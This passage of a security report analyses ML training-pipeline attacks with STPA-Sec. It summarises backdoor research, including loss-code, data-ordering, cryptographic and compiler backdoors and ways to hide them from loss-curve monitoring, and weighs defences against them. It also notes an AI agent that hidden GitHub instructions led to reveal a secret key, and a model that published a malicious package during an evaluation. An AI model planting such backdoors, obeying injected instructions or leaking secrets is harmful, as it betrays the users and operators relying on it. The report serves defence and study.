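Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov got similar results with real models. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs, and it reached 65.3 per cent accuracy with or without the attack. When an image contained a certain nine-pixel pattern, the attacked model labelled it "hen" 99 per cent of the time. They also attacked a model that judged whether film reviews were positive. The share of reviews mentioning the director Ed Wood that it judged positive rose from 53 to 98 per cent, while its ordinary accuracy went from 91.4 to 91.3 per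 cent. The attacker doesn't need to submit anything to use this backdoor, since other people's reviews can contain the name.

With the optional term, the image model also evaded the detection methods tested, and its accuracy fell by no more than 0.9 percentage points. The attack uses extra time and memory because the program has to run the model on the triggered copies as well. The code can reduce this overhead by waiting until training is nearly finished or by altering only some of the batches. Engineers would notice the remaining overhead only if they already knew how much time and memory the job should take.

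The review model had 82 million weights, far fewer than current language models. These experiments show that the method works on ordinary classifiers, but not how well it would work in a long training run for a model thousands of times larger.

### The same data in a different order

Training programs normally take examples in random order. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) examines what an attacker could do by controlling that order, for example through the software that samples the data or reads it from disk.

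Order matters because each step moves the weights before the program calculates the next gradient. For N batches, the combined effect is approximately:

θ(N+1) ≈ θ(1) − η·Σⱼ gⱼ + η²·Σⱼ Σₖ﹤ⱼ Hⱼ·gₖ

Here gⱼ is the gradient of batch j at the starting weights, and Hⱼ contains the rates at which that gradient changes as the weights move. Only the second sum depends on the order of the batches, so the attacker tries to choose an order that makes this sum move the weights in a bad direction.

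The attacker in these experiments couldn't see the target model, so the attack code trained a smaller model on the same stream of data and used that model's losses to rank the examples, for instance from easiest to hardest. The table gives the results for four ways of ordering CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| What the attacker rearranged | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
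|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.5% | 90.5% |
| The order of whole batches | 99.4–99.6% | 78–80% |
| Which images went into each batch | 17–23% | 26–31% |

Reordering whole batches was much less reliable than regrouping the images. It had almost no effect on a model that sorted news articles. When the program drew a fresh random sample for each pass through the data, reordering lowered the image classifier's accuracy by only about one percentage point, while regrouping the images was still destructive.

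Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors with unaltered images. They calculated the gradient that a batch of triggered, mislabelled images would produce, then searched 300 sampled batches of real images for one with a similar gradient. After the model trained on ten such batches, a trigger that affected 30 per cent of the image produced the attacker's label 91 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent without the attack. The rate fell to 56 per cent when the attacker had only a substitute model and could not calculate the target model's losses directly. Under the same restriction, a less conspicuous trigger of white lines worked 18 per cent of the time.

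This version of the attack both reorders and replaces batches, so some images appear repeatedly and others may not appear at all. A complete record of the images in each batch could therefore reveal the attack, even though every image is genuine.

### Tampered random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents a mathematical proof rather than an experiment. In its scenario, a client pays a company to train a classifier. The company uses the client's data and the agreed algorithm but tampers with only the random numbers.

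The algorithm, called Random Fourier Features, turns an input x into many features of the form cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)). Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. Training leaves these numbers fixed and only chooses a weight for each feature. The classifier adds up the weighted features and assigns the input to one of two classes based on the sign of the total.

A dishonest company chooses a secret key k and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The total changes sign too, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

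The informal version of the theorem assumes that certain lattice problems, which some modern encryption depends on, are hard in the worst case. These problems involve finding short distances in regular grids of points with very many dimensions. If they are hard, then for any data distribution and any ε > 0, the algorithm has a backdoor that no polynomial-time test can detect, even with access to all of the classifier's weights. A polynomial-time test is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an input of d numbers, using the backdoor changes at most d^ε of them and moves the input by a distance of at most d^ε.

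A problem called Continuous Learning With Errors links lattices to backdoors. The problem is to distinguish ordinary random numbers from numbers with a hidden repeating pattern along one secret direction. An efficient test for the backdoor would solve this problem, and therefore the lattice problems as well.

The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose random part stays fixed, whereas training adjusts all the layers in most deep networks. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor would survive such training. They also point out that anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get the key.

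### What later work adds

Four years later, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the backdoor with two standard Python numerical libraries. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers and a key that changed ten of them. The backdoored classifier was 68.8 per cent accurate and a clean one 68.4 per cent. The key reversed 87 per cent of the answers at first, and more than 99 per cent after the team corrected one parameter. None of six statistical checks distinguished the two models.

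This is good evidence that ordinary programming skills are enough to build the backdoor, but weaker evidence that nobody could detect it. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the lattice problems are hard at such small sizes. They also compared two clean models and again found no difference, which they present as a check on the power of their tests. That result shows the tests raised no false alarms, but not that they would have detected a real backdoor.

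A random key also reversed about 49 per cent of the answers, so this classifier's answers were easy to change without the secret key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) make a related criticism of the original construction in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They say an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the person who holds it, so the key gives its owner no special power.

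Their own backdoor does give its owner an advantage, and it works in deep networks. It requires inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range, a first layer that compresses them with fixed random numbers, and later layers that don't shrink or stretch differences too much. The trainer tampers only with those random numbers and obtains a secret z. The model then gives almost the same output for any input x and for x + z, even though the two inputs may look quite different. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no outsider can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. An attacker could use z to make the model treat a harmful input as harmless.

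This backdoor is also harder to detect than the one from 2022. With strong enough compression, the weights of clean and backdoored models follow nearly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester tell them apart. The restrictions still exclude many commonly used networks, particularly those that continue to train their first layer.

Goldwasser and colleagues had also outlined a backdoor for networks with ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which sets out to extend such results to modern networks, notes that the ReLU backdoor has a weaker guarantee. A test's chance of detecting it shrinks as the network grows, but not fast enough to meet the usual standard in cryptography.

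### A backdoor from the compiler

A deep-learning compiler translates a finished model into a program that runs efficiently on particular hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified TVM, a widely used compiler, so that it added a backdoor during translation. The added code checks each input for a trigger and, if it finds one, replaces the model's answer. The weights stay the same, so inspecting the data, the training run or the original model would not reveal the backdoor.

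For text, the trigger was the spacing between occurrences of one word, such as "and". Seven gaps of up to nine words each give 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. The chosen pattern did not occur in a copy of Wikipedia. For images, the trigger was a barely visible pattern in a square of 10 by 10 pixels, with 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. In the tests, the backdoor worked every time and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

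Clifford and colleagues then looked for the backdoor in one of their own compiled language models. The backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program with tens of thousands of lines. They could find it because they knew what to look for, and they consider detection impractical otherwise.

ImpNet acts after training, so it doesn't change what the model learns. However, some training programs also use compilers, and a malicious compiler could alter the gradient calculation. The fake torchtriton took the name of such a compiler, and whoever uploaded it could have tried this instead of copying files.

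### The unsafe commands

ImpNet requires adding the compiler to the diagram as another controller. The compiler's control action is to translate a model, and its process model assumes that the optimised program computes the same function as the original. The table also uses H3 (a released model does not match its reviewed source) and H7 (users receive answers that the approved model would not have given). H2 has to cover the choice of starting weights as well as later updates.

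| Experiment | Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed loss | Given | The training program updates the weights when the loss includes a term that nobody approved | H2 |
| Reordered data | Too early, too late or out of order | The training program applies updates out of their random order when an attacker has chosen the sequence | H2 |
| Tampered random numbers | Given | The training program sets the first layer when an attacker controls the random numbers | H2 |
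| ImpNet | Given | The compiler produces a program when it has added an operation that the model does not contain | H3, H7 |

None of these experiments tests skipped updates or training that runs too long, but altered code could cause either. It could skip the update for every batch that contains a certain kind of example, so the model would never learn from those examples. It could also keep training past the approved stopping point, until the model memorised its training data and did worse on new data.

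### Why loss and accuracy are weak feedback

Engineers usually monitor a training run through its loss curve and accuracy scores, but an attacker who has changed the loss code can control the numbers in the curve. In the fraud example, the loss would jump from 0 to 0.5 at the first altered calculation, which might prompt someone to investigate. The attacker could avoid the jump by making the code report the correct loss of 0 while still passing on the altered gradient.

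Accuracy scores have a different weakness, since they average over test examples that rarely contain the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested their film-review model on 5,000 reviews, so the drop in accuracy from 91.4 to 91.3 per cent is about five reviews. Chance alone typically moves a score by about 0.4 percentage points in a test of that size, so an engineer would have no reason to investigate the drop.

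Sabotage can even raise a model's accuracy on its training data. When Shumailov and colleagues reordered whole batches, the image classifier scored higher on its training images than the clean model did, but its accuracy on new images fell by 11 to 12 points. Testing on new images would reveal that loss, but the team might blame its choice of settings rather than the data loader.

### Running the training again

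An organisation could repeat the run on separate machines and compare the weights. But even honest runs differ slightly, because GPUs vary the order in which they add numbers, and the order affects the rounding. For example, a common 16-bit number format can't represent 2,049, so adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048. Adding another 1 still gives 2,048, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding the result to 2,048 gives 2,050. Later training steps can magnify such differences. A comparison loose enough to accept honest runs might also accept a tampered one.

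Engineers can force the calculations into a fixed order, though this usually slows them down. Fixing the order works best if both runs use the same hardware and software versions. But two identical installations may contain the same malicious package, and both runs would then produce the same backdoor. The second installation needs to come from independently checked sources, and the more it differs from the first, the less closely the numbers from the two runs will match.

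Checking individual steps limits the build-up of rounding errors to a single step. The original run saves its weights before and after certain steps, along with the batches, and a separate machine recalculates those steps. If an attacker had altered the loss in 10 per cent of the steps, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered step about 96 per cent of the time. The training program must not have advance access to the checker's choice of steps, or it could run those steps correctly and alter only the others.

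Sampling works much less well against the backdoor that Shumailov and colleagues planted with ten batches. Ten passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, in batches of 32, take about 15,600 steps. A sample of 30 steps would include one of the ten bad batches only about 2 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of including one would require recalculating about a quarter of the run. Even then, the recalculated step would match the original, because the program had correctly processed the batch it received. The checker has to confirm that the batch itself follows from the approved random order, which takes little enough computation to do for every step.

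Rerunning training with the same tampered random numbers would only reproduce a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe. A mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm wouldn't help either, unless it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply these numbers, that the company prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to check a language model's outputs, and its guarantees also become much weaker if an attacker can choose the random numbers.

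For a company that trains its own models, the most practical version is probably to have a separate service issue the random seed after staff have approved the code. A seed is a number from which a program generates its random numbers. A checker could then use the seed to regenerate the starting weights and the order of the data, and compare both with what the run used.

### Signed code and a signed calculation

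Signing the training code gives no protection if it already contains malicious code, as with LiteLLM's images in October 2026. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that three popular PyTorch libraries tested only the dimensions of the loss, not its value. The altered loss code would have passed those tests, so only a careful human reviewer could have stopped it.

They also propose signing a description of the loss calculation. When a framework calculates a loss, it records the operations in a graph, which it later uses to work out the gradient. An expert checks this graph once and signs it, and the training program compares each new graph with the signed one. The backdoor code has to run the model additional times, which adds operations to the graph, so the two graphs differ. The program must compare them at every training step, since the attack can work even if it alters only some steps.

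This defence assumes that the attacker controls only the loss code. An attacker who had replaced the whole framework could falsify the graph or skip the comparison. The defence would also miss reordered batches and tampered random numbers, because those change the values in the calculation but not the operations.

### Comparing compiled and uncompiled models

A team could look for a backdoor like ImpNet by running the same inputs through the original and compiled versions of a model. Rounding normally causes small differences, but a completely different answer would be suspicious. Ordinary test inputs would not reveal the backdoor, because the trigger almost never occurs by chance. A tester who knew the scheme could try all 4.8 million spacings of "and", but not all 2³⁰⁰ image patterns.

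Clifford and colleagues propose checking for backdoors while the model is in use. The server runs each input twice, once as received and once with a little random noise, which should destroy the trigger. A large difference between the answers would suggest a backdoor. The two runs must be separate, because a malicious compiler that handled them together could tamper with both. The check doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

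Running the uncompiled model alongside the compiled one on live requests would catch even that trigger whenever someone used it, provided that the uncompiled version doesn't depend on the same compromised software. But checking every request would take more computation than serving the uncompiled model alone. A company could check only decisions where a wrong answer would be very damaging, or check a random sample of requests, which might miss a trigger that an attacker uses only once.

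## What the cases share, where they differ, and what the analysis misses

The sabotage experiments changed what a model learned, but most known attackers had other goals. The table compares the experiments with the main attacks, tests and flaws from the earlier sections, and gives the most important unsafe control action for each. The hazards are unreviewed code running with credentials (H1), an altered training computation (H2), a release that does not match its source (H3), an intruder controlling the cluster (H4), blocked jobs (H5) and altered answers to users (H7).

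| Case | Controller at fault | Kind | Causal route | Hazard | Who noticed, and after how long | Confirmed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Installer | Given | Wrong process model | H1 | PyTorch, about 5 days | Files and keys copied |
| PyTorch's build machines, 2023 | Build pipeline | Given | Wrong process model | H3 | The researchers who did it | None |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Build pipeline, index | Given | Wrong process model, then forged command | H3 | Users; delay unclear | Computing time |
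| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Build pipeline, index | Given | Replaced code, then forged command | H3 | A user, 79 minutes | Credentials |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Build pipeline | Given | Replaced code and forged command | H3 | Security companies, 6 minutes | Credentials |
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | Orchestrator | Given | Missing feedback | H1, H4 | Oligo, nearly 7 months | Computing time, password hashes |
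| ShadowRay 2.0, 2024–25 | Orchestrator | Given | Missing feedback | H1, H4 | Oligo, perhaps 14 months | Computing time, passwords |
| Kubeflow, 2020–21 | Dashboard | Given | Missing feedback | H4 | Microsoft; delay unclear | Computing time |
| MLflow, August 2026 | Tracker | Given | Wrong process model | H4 | WatchTowr, within 2 days | Credentials |
| IBM's platform tests | Registry | Given | Missing feedback | H1, H3 | The testers | None |
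| ShadowMQ, 2024–25 | Inference server | Given | Wrong process model | H1, H4 | Oligo, before any known attack | None |
| NEAR AI, 2026 | Inference server | Unclear | Unclear | H4 | Unclear | Account details |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Training program | Unclear | Replaced code (alleged) | H2 or H5 | ByteDance, within about 2 months | None confirmed independently |
| Sabotage experiments | Training program, compiler | Given, or out of order | Replaced code or false inputs | H2, H3, H7 | Not applicable | None |

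Some of the causal routes are debatable, such as the one for torchtriton, which could also count as missing feedback.

### What the attackers took

Ten of the rows describe attacks on real users or companies. In eight of those, the confirmed damage was stolen credentials, files or computing time. In the other two, NEAR AI lost account details, and nobody outside ByteDance has confirmed what its intern damaged. Only the experiments definitely changed what a model learned.

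In six cases, fewer than half the total, the tools worked as designed: torchtriton, PyTorch's build machines, both ShadowRay campaigns, Kubeflow and IBM's tests. For example, pip applied its documented rule, and Ray ran the jobs people sent it. A scan for coding errors would have found nothing to fix in these tools. Security teams still need to scan for known flaws and install updates, because MLflow and the ShadowMQ servers contained mistakes that their developers could correct. Both LiteLLM attacks involved an altered tool or workflow.

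The "kind" column separates the cases poorly, because almost every entry is a command that a controller gave. The cases also include commands that somebody failed to give, such as revoking a credential, but usually at an earlier step. Investigators start with the malicious code that ran, so they tend to focus on the command that ran it.

Detection times range from minutes for LiteLLM's October release to many months for the ShadowRay campaigns. Anyone can download and examine a release on PyPI, and thousands of people may run it on the same day. But the evidence of a hijacked cluster is usually in its owner's logs, which few others can read. Oligo could read the intruders' commands only because the clusters' dashboards were open to everyone.

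### Is weight tampering rare, or hard to detect?

None of these attacks is confirmed to have secretly changed a model's weights through its training software. One likely reason is that few attackers try. Researchers who read the code in the malicious torchtriton and LiteLLM packages found that it searched for credentials and other files, and the job histories on hijacked Ray clusters showed miners and reverse shells. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a model behaves strangely. Criminals can also make money from stolen keys and GPU time immediately, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the victim deploys the model and the attacker can send it the trigger.

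However, this evidence is incomplete. An intruder with a reverse shell can run commands that do not appear in the job history, and the October version of the LiteLLM malware could load more code after installation. People noticed the attacks on packages because of signs such as a crash, a busy processor or code that did not match its repository. A careful change to the loss calculation might produce none of these signs on the training machines.

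The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that tampering is rare if investigators would seldom detect it. If they would detect nine cases in ten, they would have only a 1 per cent chance of missing both of two separate cases, so finding none would be strong evidence that tampering is very rare. If they would detect only one in fifty, they would have a 36 per cent chance of missing all of 50 separate cases. Nobody has measured the detection rate, but the experiments suggest that it would be low for a skilled attacker.

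The known cases are good evidence that criminals who hijack this software for money rarely alter model weights, but weak evidence of how an intelligence service or a patient insider would behave. Those attackers would have more reason to tamper with a model and would be unlikely to attract attention by running a cryptocurrency miner.

### A researcher, criminals and an insider

The attackers started with very different levels of access. The self-described researcher behind torchtriton needed only an unclaimed package name, while criminals used open dashboards or stolen credentials. If ByteDance's account is correct, the attacker in its case was an intern already working inside the company. Reserving package names or requiring a login does little against an insider with valid access. Having a second person review code changes would help more, as would separating permission to train models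 from permission to approve them.

The torchtriton case supports Young and Leveson's view that intent often makes little difference to the defence, since the package copied SSH keys whether or not its uploader meant harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case with no human attacker. The company's own model published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured evaluation, and the package ran on 15 real systems.

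An attacker's intent helps predict what they will target. Criminals have little use for a damaged training run, but an employee with a grievance against a research team may want to cause one. ByteDance is a single case with disputed facts, but it is the only attack in the table that seems to have targeted the training itself.

### A wargame with surveillance drones

The table shows that STPA-Sec can describe past attacks, but it doesn't show whether STPA-Sec helps defenders anticipate new ones. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, tested this in a wargame that Walsh and colleagues presented in March 2026. One team defended a system and a red team planned attacks on it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats AI red-teaming as a specialised form of a long-standing cybersecurity practice. According to Walsh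 and colleagues, earlier SEI research found that red teams often attack only the generative AI model rather than the whole system, and rarely connect their findings to real harm.

The wargame involved a swarm of drones guarding a military base. One person supervised the swarm through an AI agent, and a computer vision model looked for intruders. The defenders worked through the four steps of STPA-Sec and chose their protections. The red team did not know how the defenders had designed the system, so it used an adapted version of STPA-Sec. It worked out which functions any such system would need, such as planning a route and avoiding obstacles, and looked for unsafe commands in each. The defenders' design included all the functions the red team identified.

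Both teams listed the same four losses, although the defenders put loss of life first and the red team put sensitive information first. They also agreed on most of the hazards, but the defenders missed one, a drone that becomes uncontrollable.

The red team came up with 21 attacks. Twenty of them (95 per cent) were relevant to the system, and the defenders had not anticipated 11 (52 per cent). Ten (48 per cent) were at least partly successful. Three attacks aimed to get intruders past the drones without an alert:

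- Intruders disguise themselves as friendly troops. This failed because the defenders had planned a tagging system to identify their own side.
- Intruders create ambiguous signals elsewhere, which the drones automatically leave their route to investigate. The defenders had no protection against this, and it succeeded.
- Intruders wear printed patterns that hide them from the vision model. The teams could not settle the outcome without practical tests.

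The third example suggests that many of the other outcomes were judgements rather than the results of test flights.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks and prepare for them. The defenders anticipated ten of the 21 attacks, which is modest support for that conclusion, and the presentation includes no comparison with defenders who used another method. The sample is also so small that, even if it were a random sample of all possible attacks, the share these defenders would miss could plausibly be from 30 to 74 per cent. Both teams used the same theory, so the wargame could not reveal kinds of attack that both overlooked. It does show that two teams can apply the same method to one system and still disagree about many of the ways to attack it.

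The percentages probably do not apply to training pipelines. Many of the attacks were physical, such as jamming GPS or stretching thin wires across a drone's path. A red team would also know much more about a typical training pipeline, because much of its software is open source. And each dependency update changes the pipeline, so an analysis of it can quickly go out of date.

Other results are more relevant. One attack aimed to overwhelm the drones' operator with alerts, and an attacker could do the same to staff who review package security warnings. The red team also worked out the system's functions, which suggests that keeping a pipeline's design secret would give limited protection. A company could rely less on judgement than the SEI did by letting a red team attack a copy of its pipeline that contains fake credentials.

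### Comparison with MITRE ATLAS

Defenders can also prepare by studying what attackers and researchers have already done. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's immediate aim, such as gaining access or stealing data. Its case studies come from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises (MITRE, 2024). The July 2026 release labels 18 of its 68 case studies as incidents and 50 as exercises. The catalogue has grown quickly. The security company Trend Micro counted 31 accepted case studies when it announced its own contribution.

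That release covers only two cases from the table, torchtriton and the first ShadowRay campaign. It has no entry for the attack on LiteLLM in March, four months before the release. An analyst can still look up the techniques used in that attack, but not how the attackers combined them.

The torchtriton entry divides the attack into getting in, collecting data and sending it out. It attributes the first step to PyPI taking priority over other sources, which repeats PyTorch's incorrect explanation. STPA-Sec requires the analyst to write down the installer's process model, which would have made this mistake easier to test, though the analyst might still not have checked it. AVID's *Compromised PyTorch Dependency Chain* (2023), which credits ATLAS as its basis, lists five affected stages, from understanding the data to deployment. That gives a defender little idea of which control to change.

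MITRE also has an entry for ShadowRay in ATT&CK, its general catalogue of attacks on computer systems. The entry lists ten techniques, including a download that gave the attackers full administrator rights and the use of encoded Python code to avoid detection. Defenders can search their logs for signs of these techniques, which an STPA-Sec analysis would not normally describe in such detail.

STPA-Sec is better than ATLAS at finding a rule that nobody enforces. The ATLAS entry records Anyscale's view that Ray belongs in a safe network, but an STPA-Sec control structure shows that Ray did not check who could submit jobs, and neither did many network operators. STPA-Sec also covers omissions, such as LiteLLM's failure to revoke its exposed master key, which have no obvious place in ATLAS because it catalogues attackers' techniques.

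ATLAS also includes several exercises that the diagram of seven controllers would not have suggested:

- Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu changed a model's answers without changing its weights. They edited the chat template, which arranges users' messages before the model processes them. In GGUF, a common model format, the template is in the same file as the weights. The attack worked on 18 models and four inference engines.
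- Unit 42 registered names that former Hugging Face users had given up and published malicious models at the old addresses. Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still pointed to some of these addresses, so the researchers could run code on the machines that served the models.
- Two security companies found that chatbots sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for people to install the package.
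- Microsoft researchers hid instructions in text on GitHub for an AI agent that ran in a build pipeline. The agent then revealed a secret key from its own environment. Anthropic, which makes the agent, fixed the problem in May 2026.

The first exercise shows that a model is more than its weights. A later change to the template would alter a hash of the whole file but not a hash of the weights alone. The diagram should include both the chatbot and the pipeline agent as controllers, because the chatbot helps choose packages and the agent issues commands during a build. An analyst can use ATLAS to find such omissions and then STPA-Sec to work out what rules the new controllers need.

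### Objections to the method

STPA-Sec does not estimate how likely an attack is, which makes it hard for a security team to decide what to fix first. A supporter could reply that past attack frequencies are a poor guide because attackers adapt. For example, after LiteLLM removed its permanent publishing token, the next attacker took over the release pipeline.

That is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but a team still needs priorities. ATLAS labels its techniques "feasible", "demonstrated" or "realized", and even this rough scale would help. Judging by the cases in the table, protecting credentials should come near the top. But ranking risks only by known attacks would put weight tampering near the bottom, even though it may be the hardest to detect. The team should also consider how much damage an attack could do and whether anyone would notice it.

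The results also depend on the analyst's diagram. The analysis of the training pipeline began with seven controllers and four hazards. The case studies added three controllers (PyPI, the network's operator and the compiler) and three hazards. Analysts can revise their diagrams in STPA, and each addition improves the next analysis, but these additions came only after someone had published the attack or experiment. A second team drawing its own diagram could find some omissions earlier, as the red team did when it listed the hazard the defenders had missed.

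A company's analysis also excludes the projects it depends on. The company cannot make LiteLLM's maintainers revoke a key, but it can wait before upgrading their package, check hashes and keep credentials away from new code. These measures work well against a hijacked release but much less well against a flaw in a genuine one, such as the unsafe message format in SGLang. If every company excludes the same project, that project may go unanalysed. Its maintainers would have to do the analysis, perhaps with money or staff from the companies that use it.

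Hindsight may make the method look more powerful than it is, because an analyst who knows the attack can almost always write an unsafe control action that fits it. This matters less for torchtriton. Pip's developers had been publicly debating the rule for choosing packages since 2018, so an analyst could have identified the problem from those discussions before the attack.

LiteLLM's October attack is a harder test of STPA-Sec. An analyst could have written in advance that the pipeline must not publish code from another repository, but this would have been one item on a long list, with nothing to show it was urgent. A fair test would give analysts only the documents that existed before an attack and compare their predictions with what happened. A second group could do the same using ATLAS. This would provide the comparison that the SEI's wargame lacked.
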